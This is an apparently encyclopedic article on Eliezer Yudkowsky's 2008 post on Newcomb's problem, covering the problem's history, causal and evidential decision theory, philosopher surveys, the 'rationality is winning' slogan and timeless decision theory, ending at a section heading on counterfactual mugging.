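# "Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality": Yudkowsky's argument that rationalists should win

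## Newcomb's problem and the case for two boxes before 2008

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. A person faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one. The person may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted the choice. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the person to take both. The person knows all of this. Philosophers call taking only the opaque box one-boxing, and taking both two-boxing.

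On 31 January 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality, published "Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality" on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argued for taking one box, because a way of reasoning that predictably leaves its followers poorer is not rational. Philosophers had by then been debating the problem for almost forty years, and many had concluded that one should take both boxes.

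### Where the problem came from

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory in California, thought of the problem in 1960 but never published it, according to *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010). Benford, who had worked with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb would have taken just the one box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick heard about the puzzle at a cocktail party. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) says the Princeton mathematician David Kruskal passed it on to him, though Wolpert and Benford list Martin Kruskal, not David, among the people Newcomb talked with. Nozick wrote about the problem in his dissertation and then in the essay that made it famous, *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969). He observed that people found the answer obvious but split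 almost evenly on what it was, "with large numbers thinking that the opposing half is just being silly".

Martin Gardner brought the problem to a wider public in his *Scientific American* column of July 1973. He received so many letters that he asked Nozick to go through them, and Nozick's reply fills most of a second column, Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. The remaining 22 proposed some way of cheating or held that the set-up was impossible. In his reply, Nozick also closed a loophole by stipulating that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor expects you to decide by some random event, such as a coin toss.

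### The dominance argument

The case for two boxes starts from the order of events. The predictor has already either put the million in the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing the chooser does now will change that. The two possible states of the box and the chooser's two options give four possible outcomes.

| | The predictor expected one box (opaque box full) | The predictor expected two boxes (opaque box empty) |
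|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. An option dominates another when it does better in every possible state of the world, and under the principle of dominance, the chooser should take it. Nozick considered a variant in which the opaque box is transparent at the back and someone has been staring into it for a week. He thought this didn't change the decision, but it does make the argument harder to reject, because a friend behind the box would want you to take both whatever she saw.

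Many of Gardner's correspondents objected that dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states are probabilistically independent of the acts. In Newcomb's problem they are not, because if a person takes only the opaque box, it very probably contains the $1,000,000. The table also depends on how the states are defined. If the columns are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", taking both boxes pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, taking one pays $1,000,000 or nothing, and neither option dominates.

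Nozick had formulated the same restriction in his original essay and then rejected it because of cases like this one. A man knows that his father is either S, who died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, or T, who did not carry the gene for it. The gene also inclines people toward scholarly life. The man must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and would somewhat prefer graduate school. He might reason that he should play baseball because choosing scholarship would be evidence that S was his father. Nozick, in Gardner's column, calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice is evidence about who his father was, but it has no influence on the fact. Nozick concluded that probabilistic dependence is not enough to set dominance aside, and that what matters is whether the act affects the state.

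Nozick was careful not to claim too much for this parallel. A clear case does not settle an unclear one just by resembling it, since whatever makes the second case unclear might also be a reason to decide it differently. Anyone who offers the parallel should therefore explain why Newcomb's problem feels harder. Nozick asked the same of the one-boxers who had written that the situation was equivalent to one in which you choose first, in the open, and the predictor then fills the boxes.

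Dismissing the predictor as a fantasy does not remove the problem, because its structure requires only an inferior act that is correlated with a good state it does nothing to bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* lists more ordinary instances, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two isolated players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. If the players are psychological twins who know that they think alike, each one's cooperation is strong evidence of the other's but has no effect on it.

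### Two ways to calculate expected utility

The rival principle in Nozick's essay was to maximise expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, the recommended choice depends on which probabilities one uses, and the dispute over which to use produced two theories.

Evidential decision theory (EDT), which follows the work of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, uses the probability of each state conditional on the act. Writing A for an act, S for a state and u for the value of an outcome:

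V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A and S)

Suppose the predictor is right with probability p whichever way the person chooses, and let a dollar be worth one unit of utility. A one-boxer then finds a full box with probability p, and a two-boxer finds one with probability 1 − p:

V(one box) = p × $1,000,000

V(two boxes) = $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when p, the probability that the predictor is right, exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin flip. Many of Gardner's readers worked out this figure themselves. When p is 0.99, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

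The exact cutoff depends on treating utility as proportional to money. William Riker, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers differ only in how they value money. Nozick replied that two people could make all the same choices among ordinary gambles and still choose differently in Newcomb's problem.

Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces the conditional probability with one that tracks what the act would bring about. Robert Stalnaker proposed the idea in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, developed it and made it public. Their formula uses the probability of a conditional, written here as A > S, "if A were done, S would hold":

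U(A) = Σ P(A > S) × u(A and S)

The prediction lies in the past, so the opaque box would be full if the person took one box exactly when it would be full if she took both. Both conditionals therefore have the same probability, which is just the probability q that the box is full:

U(one box) = q × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = $1,000 + q × $1,000,000

The difference is $1,000 for every value of q, which agrees with dominance. A two-boxer may think q is low, and even be almost certain that the box is empty, and will still take both. In 1981 Lewis gave a version that does not use conditionals. It averages over complete hypotheses about what does and does not depend causally on the agent's present acts, and it gives the same answer in Newcomb's problem.

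Some philosophers hold that one-boxing is rational if the predictor is perfect, because the only possible outcomes are then $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. Causalists disagree because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a one-boxer who is certain to get $1,000,000 would still have done better by taking both boxes.

Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that even EDT recommends taking both boxes. On his account, the predictor bases the prediction on the person's beliefs and desires, which also produce her choice. Once she knows them, her choice tells her nothing more about the prediction, so P(S | A) is the same for both acts and two-boxing comes out ahead by $1,000. The argument requires her to know herself well while she is still deciding. In the standard problem, her choice remains evidence about what is in the box, so EDT recommends taking only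 one.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have a more direct argument than any formula. Most players who took one box are millionaires, most who took two have $1,000, and everyone could have predicted this. The argument takes its name from the taunt that opens Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981): if two-boxers are so smart, why aren't they rich? *Newcomb's problem*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Notre Dame, adds that a bystander betting on the players would rationally back the one-boxers to leave with more. The player has the same evidence as the bystander, so on this argument she has no reason to act as if she believed otherwise.

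Nozick pointed out to Gardner's readers that someone persuaded by dominance takes both boxes even though she expects to leave with only $1,000. She accepts that forecast but disputes how one-boxers compare the choices. William Bamberger, an economist at Wayne State University, had already written to Gardner that one-boxers were comparing the average takings of two groups of people, when they should have compared the alternatives open to one person. Taking both boxes gets that person $1,000 more than taking one, whether the opaque box is empty ($1,000 rather than nothing) or full ($1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000).

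Lewis gave a similar answer. He wrote that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because by the time they chose "there were no millions to be had". The riches "were reserved for the irrational". He quoted Gibbard and Harper's moral that a good enough predictor who rewards predicted irrationality will make the irrational rich. Lewis preferred to say "pre-rewarded", so that nobody would think the irrational act causes the money to be there. On this view, the predictor pays for a disposition detected in advance, and the payment is no evidence about which choice is right once the boxes are in place.

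He then asked whether one-boxers had to accept this moral, and decided, with regret, that they did not. Suppose the predictor instead promises the million for whichever choice is irrational according to EDT. If that choice is one-boxing, the million goes to people who take one box, so taking one box is excellent evidence of a million and EDT recommends it. If it is two-boxing, the same reasoning shows that EDT recommends two-boxing. If EDT is indifferent, the predictor never leaves a million, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000 and EDT is not indifferent. All three cases lead to a contradiction, so a predictor can coherently promise to enrich people who violate CDT but not people who violate EDT.

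Lewis, one of CDT's main architects, made a considerable concession by calling the dispute "a standoff". Two-boxers can consistently hold that the one-boxers' millions prove nothing. One-boxers can consistently hold that the millions prove a great deal, because by their standard a choice is rational if they expect it alone to be richly pre-rewarded. The taunt therefore persuades only people who already judge acts by what they indicate, and the causalist reply persuades only people who already judge acts by what they cause.

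### Binding oneself beforehand

CDT has a different recommendation for someone who learns of the game before the predictor examines her. Suppose she hears about it on Monday, the predictor will examine her and fill the boxes on Tuesday, and she will choose on Wednesday. On Monday she can still influence what goes into the opaque box. If she can precommit, meaning bind herself now to a later choice, she should commit to taking only that box. She could, for instance, sign a contract that would cost her a fortune if she took the other box too. The predictor will see the contract and very probably put the million in the opaque box.

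The expected payoffs are the same as in the earlier EDT calculation. If she signs the contract, she expects p × $1,000,000. If she doesn't, she will probably take both boxes, and she expects $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000. This time the comparison also holds under CDT, because signing comes before the prediction and helps cause it. If p is 0.99, she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the contract.

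If she has not signed a contract by Wednesday, under CDT she should take both boxes, even if she had intended to take one. She can no longer affect the prediction, and leaving the $1,000 behind would not change that. Several of Gardner's readers planned to resolve on one box while the predictor was watching, and some of them hoped to switch to both at the last moment. Nozick remarked, "They gave the predictor too little credit".

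A person might also train herself into a disposition to one-box, though she would still be free to take both boxes on the day. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causalist can say that cultivating the disposition was rational but that the act it leads to is irrational. The causalist can also say that an unprepared two-boxer prepared badly but chose well in her circumstances. In each case the two verdicts are consistent because they concern different acts at different times. Even so, the causalist's view implies that a follower of CDT who expects to face the predictor has reason to become someone who will not follow CDT.

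### How philosophers divide

Nozick's even split was an impression, and Gardner's readers were self-selected. The first systematic count came in November 2009, nearly two years after Yudkowsky's post, when PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, surveyed philosophers. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers 2013) reports answers from 931 of the 1,972 regular faculty at 99 leading departments, most of them in English-speaking countries. Of these respondents, 31.4% favored two boxes and 21.3% favored one. The other 47.4% were undecided, did not know the problem well enough, skipped it or gave some other answer. About 60% of those who took a side favored two boxes.

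Excluding "other" answers, 70.38% of decision theorists chose two boxes, compared with 59.07% of everyone else. However, only 31 respondents listed decision theory as a specialty, so the gap amounts to three or four people at most.

The 2020 survey reached 1,785 philosophers, 714 of whom skipped this question or said they were not familiar enough with it. Of the remaining 1,071, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39.03% accepted or leaned toward two boxes and 31.19% toward one. PhilPapers warns against comparing these figures with those from 2009 because the population and the counting method both changed. In each survey, two-boxing was the most common answer, but well under half of all respondents favored it. It is fair to call two-boxing the dominant view among philosophers who take a side, and probably more so among decision theorists, though the 2009 survey included very few of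 them.

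## The January 2008 post and the definition of rationality as winning

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, the predictor is Omega, a superintelligence from another galaxy that sets down the two boxes and flies off before the person chooses. Omega has been right in all 100 games observed so far, far above the 50.05% accuracy at which one-boxing starts to pay better under EDT. Yudkowsky understood the consensus among decision theorists to be that one should take both boxes, and that Omega merely rewards people with irrational dispositions. The post explains why he disagreed with that consensus.

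Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked out a rival theory, but he did not present it in the post. He said that writing it up would take a small book, and that he wrote too slowly to justify the time unless somebody would accept the result as a PhD thesis. He acknowledged that verbal arguments for one-boxing are easy to find, and that the hard part is "coherent math" that recommends one box without giving absurd advice on other problems. The post explains his motives for seeking such a theory, and near the end he concedes that they are not "a knockdown criticism of causal decision theory".

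### An AI that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky's first argument starts from the view, which defenders of CDT accept, that a person who can precommit to taking one box before the prediction should do so. His own field was self-modifying AI, and he applied the point to a program that can rewrite its own code, for which precommitment is easy. If the program is built to two-box but foresees that it might meet Omega, it will rewrite itself to one-box. If it expects problems of this general kind without knowing their exact form, it will need to change more broadly, becoming an agent whose dispositions earn high rewards on all of them. Yudkowsky said that his unpublished theory described such an agent formally.

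A causalist can accept nearly all of this, because rewriting the code before the prediction is a form of precommitment, like signing a contract. But under CDT, an AI that first hears of the game after Omega has filled the boxes has no reason to rewrite its code.

### What counts as winning

Yudkowsky held "above all else" that "Rational agents should WIN." He used winning to mean achieving whatever one values. A person who cares about other people wins by making them happy, and a person who cares about the world a million years from now wins by making that future go well. He was arguing against a stereotype he called Hollywood Rationality, in which rational people are selfish or short-sighted and predictably lose to bolder people, as Spock does to Captain Kirk in *Star Trek*.

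The principle directly contradicts the view that two-boxing loses but is rational anyway. It does not by itself contradict causalists such as Lewis, who thought that two-boxers do as well as anyone in their position could. Yudkowsky acknowledged the difference and addressed that defence separately.

He also insisted that methods of reasoning must serve an agent's values. The philosopher Vann McGee had argued that people need bounded utility functions, which limit how good any outcome can be, because otherwise an infinite series of bets could leave them with a sure loss. Yudkowsky replied that he puts no limit on the value of a longer life. However large N is, he would not prefer an 80.0001% chance of living N years to an 80% chance of living forever plus a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex of years. He took this preference to prove that his utility function is unbounded. That doesn't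 quite follow, since someone who assigned a large but finite extra value to living forever would have the same preference. His main point doesn't depend on the proof, though. He would discard a method that works only for people with different values. He compared changing the values instead to deciding to prefer $1,000 to $1,000,000 so that two-boxing looks good.

### Whether Omega rewards irrationality

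Yudkowsky answered the charge that Omega favors the irrational by imagining two other beings. One rewards everybody born with a particular gene, whatever they choose. The other rewards people who describe their options in English and choose the alphabetically last one, but gives nothing to a person who picks the same option for a different reason. Omega, by contrast, responds only to the predicted choice, not to the "ritual of cognition" (Yudkowsky's phrase for a fixed procedure of reasoning) behind it. People who one-box receive the same million whether they decide by careful argument, habit or superstition.

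Omega would fill the box for a follower of CDT who was somehow going to take only that box, which answers the complaint that Omega penalises people for reasoning as causalists do. But Gibbard and Harper had said that a predictor can reward predicted irrational behavior. If one-boxing is irrational, Omega rewards irrationality however people come to choose it, so Yudkowsky still needed a reason to call one-boxing rational.

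His contrast also depends on how Omega makes its predictions. Suppose a gene leads nearly all its carriers to take one box, and Omega fills the box only for carriers. Omega's record could look just as impressive, but the money would depend on the gene, and a non-carrier who decided on one box after careful thought would find it empty. The argument therefore works only if Omega would have made a different prediction had the person been going to choose differently. A long run of correct predictions suggests this but does not guarantee it.

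### Taking one box without believing that the choice fills it

Yudkowsky next imagined a causalist objecting that a one-boxer must believe something impossible, that a choice made now can affect what Omega has already done. Yudkowsky denied that he needed any such belief: "I can just… take only box B." A person can know that Omega has left and still decline the $1,000. Some of his readers did accept the belief. One commenter wrote that 100 correct predictions out of 100 would make backward causation seem very likely, and another answered that accurate prediction does not require it.

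The causalist, however, wanted a reason to one-box, and Yudkowsky gave one by reversing the usual order of inquiry. He proposed starting with the agents who leave with the most money, developing a theory of which agents those are, and using that theory to work out what is reasonable. Philosophers had instead started with an idea of the reasonable decision and then asked whether reasonable people end up with a lot of money. One-boxing may seem unreasonable only because it departs from how people currently reason.

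The result of this method depends on which players are compared. Across all the players, one-boxers are far richer. Among players with the same contents in the opaque box, a two-boxer would be $1,000 ahead, as Bamberger pointed out in his letter to Gardner. But in Omega's 100 games, nobody took both boxes and found the opaque one full, and nobody took one box and found it empty. No actual cases therefore support the comparison that favors two-boxing, and the causalist must rely on what would have happened if players had chosen differently.

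*Why one-box?*, a 2013 post on LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, presents the disagreement as an imaginary dialogue. The two-boxer agrees that one-boxing agents win, and that winning means ending up with the most utility, but credits a decision only with the winnings it causes. On this view, the decision doesn't cause the million, which depends on what type of agent the person was when Omega made the prediction. The one-boxer calls this a convoluted definition of winning. In the comments, a reader objected that two-boxers treat decisions as if they had no cause, when an agent's type produces them. The post's author replied that two-boxers can agree that decisions have causes. They claim only that we should work out an act's effects by imagining a different act with the same past.

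### Rachel and Irene

The philosopher James Joyce had already replied to the taunt about riches in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), and Yudkowsky quoted his reply at length. In Joyce's version, a psychologist puts $1,000,000 in a person's bank account if he predicts that she will refuse an offer of $1,000. Rachel takes the $1,000, and Irene refuses it. Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich. Rachel answers that she and the psychologist both know she is not the type who refuses, so she could reasonably think that $1,000 was the most she was going to get.

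Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the type to refuse the extra $1,000. Joyce has Rachel admit that she does, and argues that this doesn't undermine her choice, because Rachel is "wishing for Irene’s options, not sanctioning her choice". Irene was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and Rachel between nothing and $1,000. Rachel would gladly trade her options for Irene's, but she would still take the extra $1,000.

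Yudkowsky answered that you should never end up envying another person's mere choices, a principle he called part of his definition of rationality. You may envy someone's genes, if Omega rewards genes, or their naturally happy disposition. But Irene got her million only because of her choice, however she arrived at it, and Rachel could have made the same choice. He therefore advised Rachel to "Just do the act you envy."

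Yudkowsky and Joyce disagree about whether a choice includes the disposition behind it. Yudkowsky wrote that Rachel envies Irene only her choice, and then that Rachel wishes she had a disposition to choose differently. He could treat the two as one because Omega cares about dispositions only as a guide to choices. Joyce separates them, since the disposition existed when the psychologist made the prediction and settled which options each woman would have, while the choice came afterwards. If Rachel copied Irene's refusal and everything earlier stayed the same, she would go home with nothing. If she had been disposed to copy it, the psychologist would very probably have known, and she would be rich. Later defenders of CDT built their main reply on this difference in options.

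Yudkowsky warned against treating a good choice as an unfair advantage. Someone deciding whether to jump off a cliff shouldn't complain that people who don't jump have the advantage of not jumping. But not jumping causes survival, so CDT recommends it too. The analogy counts against CDT only if a choice deserves credit for the prediction of that choice, as it does for its effects.

He also asked whether a person facing the boxes would spend an extra hour looking for an argument that one-boxing is rational, if she were confident that she would find one convincing and then find the box full. This would be odd, since people normally reason to find the best choice, not to justify a particular one. Under CDT, the hour would leave her worse off, because Omega has already left and being convinced would cost her $1,000. Anyone tempted to spend the hour is already treating her own choice as a reason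 to expect the million.

### The sick daughter and the asteroid

Yudkowsky suspected that two-boxing comes easily to people because the money isn't really in front of them, so he raised the stakes. In one version, your daughter has a disease that is 90% fatal. The transparent box holds a serum with a 20% chance of curing her, and the opaque box may hold one with a 95% chance. In another, an asteroid is heading for Earth. The transparent box holds a deflector that works 10% of the time, and the opaque box may hold one that always works. He wrote that if you would then wish with all your power that taking one box were reasonable, "maybe it’s time to update your definition of reasonableness".

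Suppose that Omega is right 99% of the time, that the two serums work independently, and that the daughter would not recover without treatment. Together, the two serums would have a 96% chance of curing her.

Chance of a cure with one box = 0.99 × 95% ≈ 94%

Chance of a cure with two boxes = 0.99 × 20% + 0.01 × 96% ≈ 21%

A causalist parent can still argue that the extra serum helps in either case, since it raises the chance from 95% to 96% if the opaque box is full and from 0% to 20% if it is empty. In the asteroid case, the extra deflector adds nothing when the opaque box is full, so taking both is never worse but is not always better. The higher stakes barely change the causal argument, so they test whether the reader still believes it.

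Readers disagreed about what to do when lives were at stake. In the comments on *Why one-box?*, one contributor would take the single box because doing so saves the daughter, whether or not a theory supports it, and added that a long argument for a conclusion one knows to be wrong must contain a mistake. The poster replied that the daughter dies because of the parent's type at the time of the prediction, which the parent can no longer control. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post was more inclined to take both boxes when lives were at stake, without proof that Omega's predictions were reliable. That doubt has some basis, because even by the reasoning of EDT, Omega must be right about 56% of the time before one-boxing gives the daughter the better chance. The threshold is this high because the serum in the transparent box is worth much more, relative to what the other box may hold, than the $1,000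 was in the original problem.

### Winning and Bayesian reasoning

Yudkowsky had long urged his readers to trust Bayesian reasoning, which means updating beliefs by the rules of probability and choosing acts by their expected utility. He could not define rationality as both Bayesian reasoning and winning, because the two might differ, so he chose winning. He believed on the evidence that the laws of winning had turned out to be Bayesian mathematics. But if Bayesian reasoning ever earned systematically lower rewards than some alternative, purely because of the decisions it led to, he held that "Bayes has to go out the window". He applied the same standard to belief, saying that nobody should hold a "reasonable" belief that differs from the one that seems most likely to be true.

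Defining rationality as winning stops people from redefining success as obedience to a procedure, but it doesn't tell them which procedure succeeds. Comparing a choice with its alternatives requires saying what each alternative would have brought, and EDT and CDT disagree about that. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Winning isn't enough* makes a broader version of this criticism. The research group reports hearing that one can choose between CDT, EDT and newer theories by seeing which gets the most utility. It replies that winning "offers very little guidance", because a very wide range of beliefs and decisions counts as rational on some readings of "winning".

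### The 2009 correction and the objections to the slogan

The 2008 slogan soon circulated as "Rationalists should win", and Yudkowsky came to regret it. On 3 April 2009 he published a follow-up on LessWrong, "Rationality is Systematized Winning". He wrote that people seemed to think anyone who declared themselves a rationalist would gain an invincible spirit and get everything without effort. He had meant to warn people who keep losing and console themselves that they were reasonable and the universe was unfair. He argued that if a supposedly irrational rival beats you "on a systematic and predictable basis", you should reconsider what you call rational. He offered "systematized winning" as one of several possible replacements and asked readers for something better.

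Many commenters objected that a rational agent maximises expected success, given what it knows, and may still fail. One cited Garry Kasparov, who played rationally against the chess computer Deep Blue and lost. Yudkowsky replied that people use this definition to defend ruined plans. He gave the example of failed trading companies that blamed a market event that should not have happened even once in the lifetime of the universe. Other commenters answered that a bad excuse does not refute the definition, since the companies' expectations were unreasonable.

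The objectors were right that a single good outcome doesn't show that a choice was rational. A later commenter imagined a planet where nearly everyone is miserable and the only rich people are lottery winners, although every ticket costs more than it returns on average. Yudkowsky had told readers to be wary of calling anyone a winner except the agent "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility". On that planet, the agent would be a foolish gambler who got lucky. The word "systematized" in the definition excludes this gambler, because buying tickets loses money overall.

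Losing often is also different from losing systematically. A 1% chance of $1,000,000 pays nothing 99 times in 100, but it is worth $10,000 on average, ten times as much as a sure $1,000. Joe Carlsmith, in *On expected utility, part 2*, argues that predictably losing can be acceptable for such reasons, but adds that a loss is still a loss and that expected utility is no excuse for giving up on actually winning. In Newcomb's problem, everyone can foresee that one-boxers will do better, and luck plays no part. Still, changing "winning" to "expected winning" does not settle the case against CDT, because CDT also maximises an expected value and differs from EDT in which probabilities it uses.

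Another commenter proposed an Omega that fills the opaque box if and only if the person is irrational, and compared the result to Russell's paradox. If "rational" just means "winning", Omega cannot keep this promise. If one-boxing is irrational, one-boxers get the million, so one-boxing wins and is rational after all. If two-boxing is irrational, two-boxers get $1,001,000, which makes two-boxing rational too. Lewis had shown in much the same way that no predictor can enrich people for violating EDT. The promise makes sense if Omega uses an independent test of irrationality, such as whether the person reasoned in a particular way. But then Omega resembles the being that rewards the alphabetical method, and the losers would be envying more than a mere choice.

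Other readers took the slogan to mean that rational people should be successful in life. In May 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the research institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, explained why success is a poor measure of rationality. People whose beliefs and choices are highly rational can still fail because they lack money, intelligence or the willpower to carry out their decisions. He wrote that rationality does predict success, but only weakly at the levels people can currently reach by training, and that inheriting a billion dollars would be a more reliable route. He reconciled this with the 2008 post by citing its principle that people should not envy others' choices, which still allows them to envy others' resources or work ethic. Some commenters disagreed about willpower, arguing that giving in to weakness is itself a choice. Muehlhauser also defined rationality by logic, probability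 theory and Bayesian decision theory, which Yudkowsky had treated as secondary to winning in 2008.

Yudkowsky later listed writing too much about rational belief and too little about rational action as one of his mistakes. Raymond Arnold quotes this in *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning* (2023) and agrees. He thinks the community was probably right to turn toward its members' personal problems, though it might have gone too far.

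On 26 December 2023 Yudkowsky reworded the idea again, in a passage that a reader copied into the comments under the 2009 follow-up. He wished he had used more technical language, so that people who met the phrase out of context would not think they understood it. He now wrote that how much you are winning is "a sanity check on the maximum amount of rational you can claim", which makes success a check on claims to rationality and no longer a definition of it. He advised anyone who calls some other course more rational than the winning "action-strategy" to "check the meaning of your words and not just your reasoning". This advice applies to Newcomb's problem, where causalists grant that one-boxing is the winning strategy to adopt before the prediction but deny that it is the winning action afterwards. The term "action-strategy" combines the action and the strategy, which causalists want to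 evaluate separately.

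## Decision theories built to take one box, 2009 to 2020

In the 2008 post, Yudkowsky called for a precise theory that recommends one box without giving absurd advice on other problems, but he had not yet published one. Over the next twelve years, he and others around LessWrong developed timeless decision theory (TDT), updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) to meet that standard. All three keep the usual expected-utility calculation but change which facts an agent treats as varying when she imagines acting differently.

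In March 2009 Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong contributor, posted a puzzle called "Counterfactual Mugging". That July, Yudkowsky wrote that his unpublished theory could handle Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and listed others, including Nesov's, for which he had no general answer. Wei Dai, another contributor, saw little hope that Yudkowsky would publish soon. In August Dai combined ideas from the forum with some of his own in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He also asked why Yudkowsky hadn't mentioned that his theory was mainly about logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Yudkowsky answered later that month with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), which he labelled a follow-up to the 2008 post, and he produced a long paper the next year.

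### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) builds the theory from an example about two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. A person has inspected both and knows that each is about to multiply 678 by 987. She hasn't worked out the answer, but she has heard that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she thinks the two are equally likely.

In a standard causal diagram, arrows run from causes to effects, and two effects that don't influence each other become independent once all their causes are known. This person knows the complete starting state of both calculators, so the diagram implies a 25% chance that the calculator in Mongolia will show the first number and the one on Neptune the second. Yudkowsky remarked that you would not pay even 10 cents for a bet that wins $100 if this happens.

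Yudkowsky repaired the diagram by adding a node for the unknown result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. The node represents the person's uncertainty about the arithmetic, which remains even when she knows all the physical facts. He did not mean that numbers act on physical objects.

Yudkowsky then treated a decision as the result of a computation. In his example, Andy's mind runs on a computer. At 7 a.m. the predictor copies him, plays the game with the copy, and fills the opaque box only if the copy takes one box. Andy chooses at 8 a.m. The diagram has one node for the output of Andy's decision computation. One arrow runs from it to Andy's own choice, and another runs to the copy's choice, which determines whether the opaque box is filled.

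TDT's rule is to "choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". Andy sets the node to each possible value in turn and follows the arrows. If the output is "one box", the copy takes one box, the opaque box is full, and Andy gets $1,000,000. If the output is "both boxes", the opaque box is empty and he gets $1,000. Under CDT, he would vary only his own act at 8 a.m. and hold the copy's choice fixed.

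A predictor need not run a perfect copy of Andy's computation. Yudkowsky represented a less reliable predictor by an arrow from that computation to the prediction, with a probability of error attached. The expected payoffs are then the same as under EDT, so one-boxing has a much higher expected payoff when the predictor is 99% accurate. Andy believes that his choice and the prediction both depend on the same computation, so he does not need to believe that his choice affects the past.

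Yudkowsky's main argument for the diagram concerned Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games. Bob correctly forecasts every other player's winnings by linking the player's choice to the prediction. When his own turn comes, he removes that link. Yudkowsky asked why Bob thinks he is a special case. Causalists answer that forecasting an act and choosing one are different tasks, and that a chooser wants to know what the act itself would bring about.

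Yudkowsky acknowledged that no experiment can settle this, because the theories differ only about the results of decisions that the agent does not make. He suggested that a causalist could take one box once, out of curiosity, to see what happens. He also imagined the causalist's counterproposal, in which an outside force unknown to the predictor presses the one-box button. The predictor can foresee the curious player's choice and will fill the box, but it can't foresee the outside force, so a player whom it expects to two-box will find the box empty. The results differ because each side has chosen the experiment that matches its own view of what "acting differently" means.

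A commenter on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* soon described a game that TDT seems to lose. Omega asks a person to submit an AI to play a Prisoner's Dilemma against Omega's AIs, which run TDT and know the submitted program. Each of Omega's AIs is equally likely to face the submitted program or another TDT player. If the person submits a CDT program, which always defects, a TDT player would average 2.5 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. The CDT program then scores 6 points, while a TDT program would have scored 5. Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed success only on problems where the payoff depends on the decision and not on the algorithm behind it. This restriction is reasonable, but it makes the case for TDT depend on which problems count. The later FDT literature calls problems that meet the restriction fair.

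### The smoking lesion

TDT and EDT recommend the same choices in the cases so far, but different choices in the smoking lesion, a standard counterexample to EDT. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), smoking does not cause cancer. Instead, a lesion makes people love smoking and also causes a fatal cancer in 99% of those who have it. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. She cannot tell whether she has the lesion.

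If all smokers have the lesion and no one else does, the figures for EDT match those in Newcomb's problem. Refraining is worth $990,000 and smoking $11,000, so she should refrain. But refraining does nothing to protect her. In the TDT diagram, no arrow runs from the output of her decision computation to the lesion, so her chance of cancer, c, stays the same whichever option she considers:

U(smoke) = (1 − c) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

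U(refrain) = (1 − c) × $1,000,000

She should smoke, as CDT also recommends. TDT thus gives the popular answer in both problems, unlike the standard forms of the two older theories.

Nozick had challenged one-boxers to say how Newcomb's problem differs from cases like that of the man whose father may have carried a gene. Yudkowsky answered with a test that causalists can apply themselves. Before the prediction, a follower of CDT would gladly bind herself to take one box. She would see no point in binding herself not to smoke, because the lesion, unlike the prediction, doesn't depend on how she is going to decide. This difference meets Nozick's challenge, but a causalist can accept it and still deny that it matters once the boxes are in place.

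Yudkowsky and Soares came to think that the smoking lesion was "badly confused". If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and smoking would no longer be correlated with the lesion. They preferred a case in which a homeowner hears a rumour that her house has a termite infestation that will cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if the house is sound and she is going to pay, or if the house is infested and she is going to refuse.

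Once she has the letter, paying would be proof that the house is sound, so EDT tells her to pay. But paying has no effect on termites. Writing t for the probability of an infestation, the average losses are:

Loss for someone who pays = t × $1,000,000 + (1 − t) × $1,000

Loss for someone who refuses = t × $1,000,000

Under both CDT and FDT, she should refuse. Eells had defended EDT by arguing that an agent who knows her own motives learns nothing more from her act. That defence fails here, because what the letter means still depends on whether she pays, even if she knows herself perfectly.

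### Counterfactual mugging and updateless decision theory

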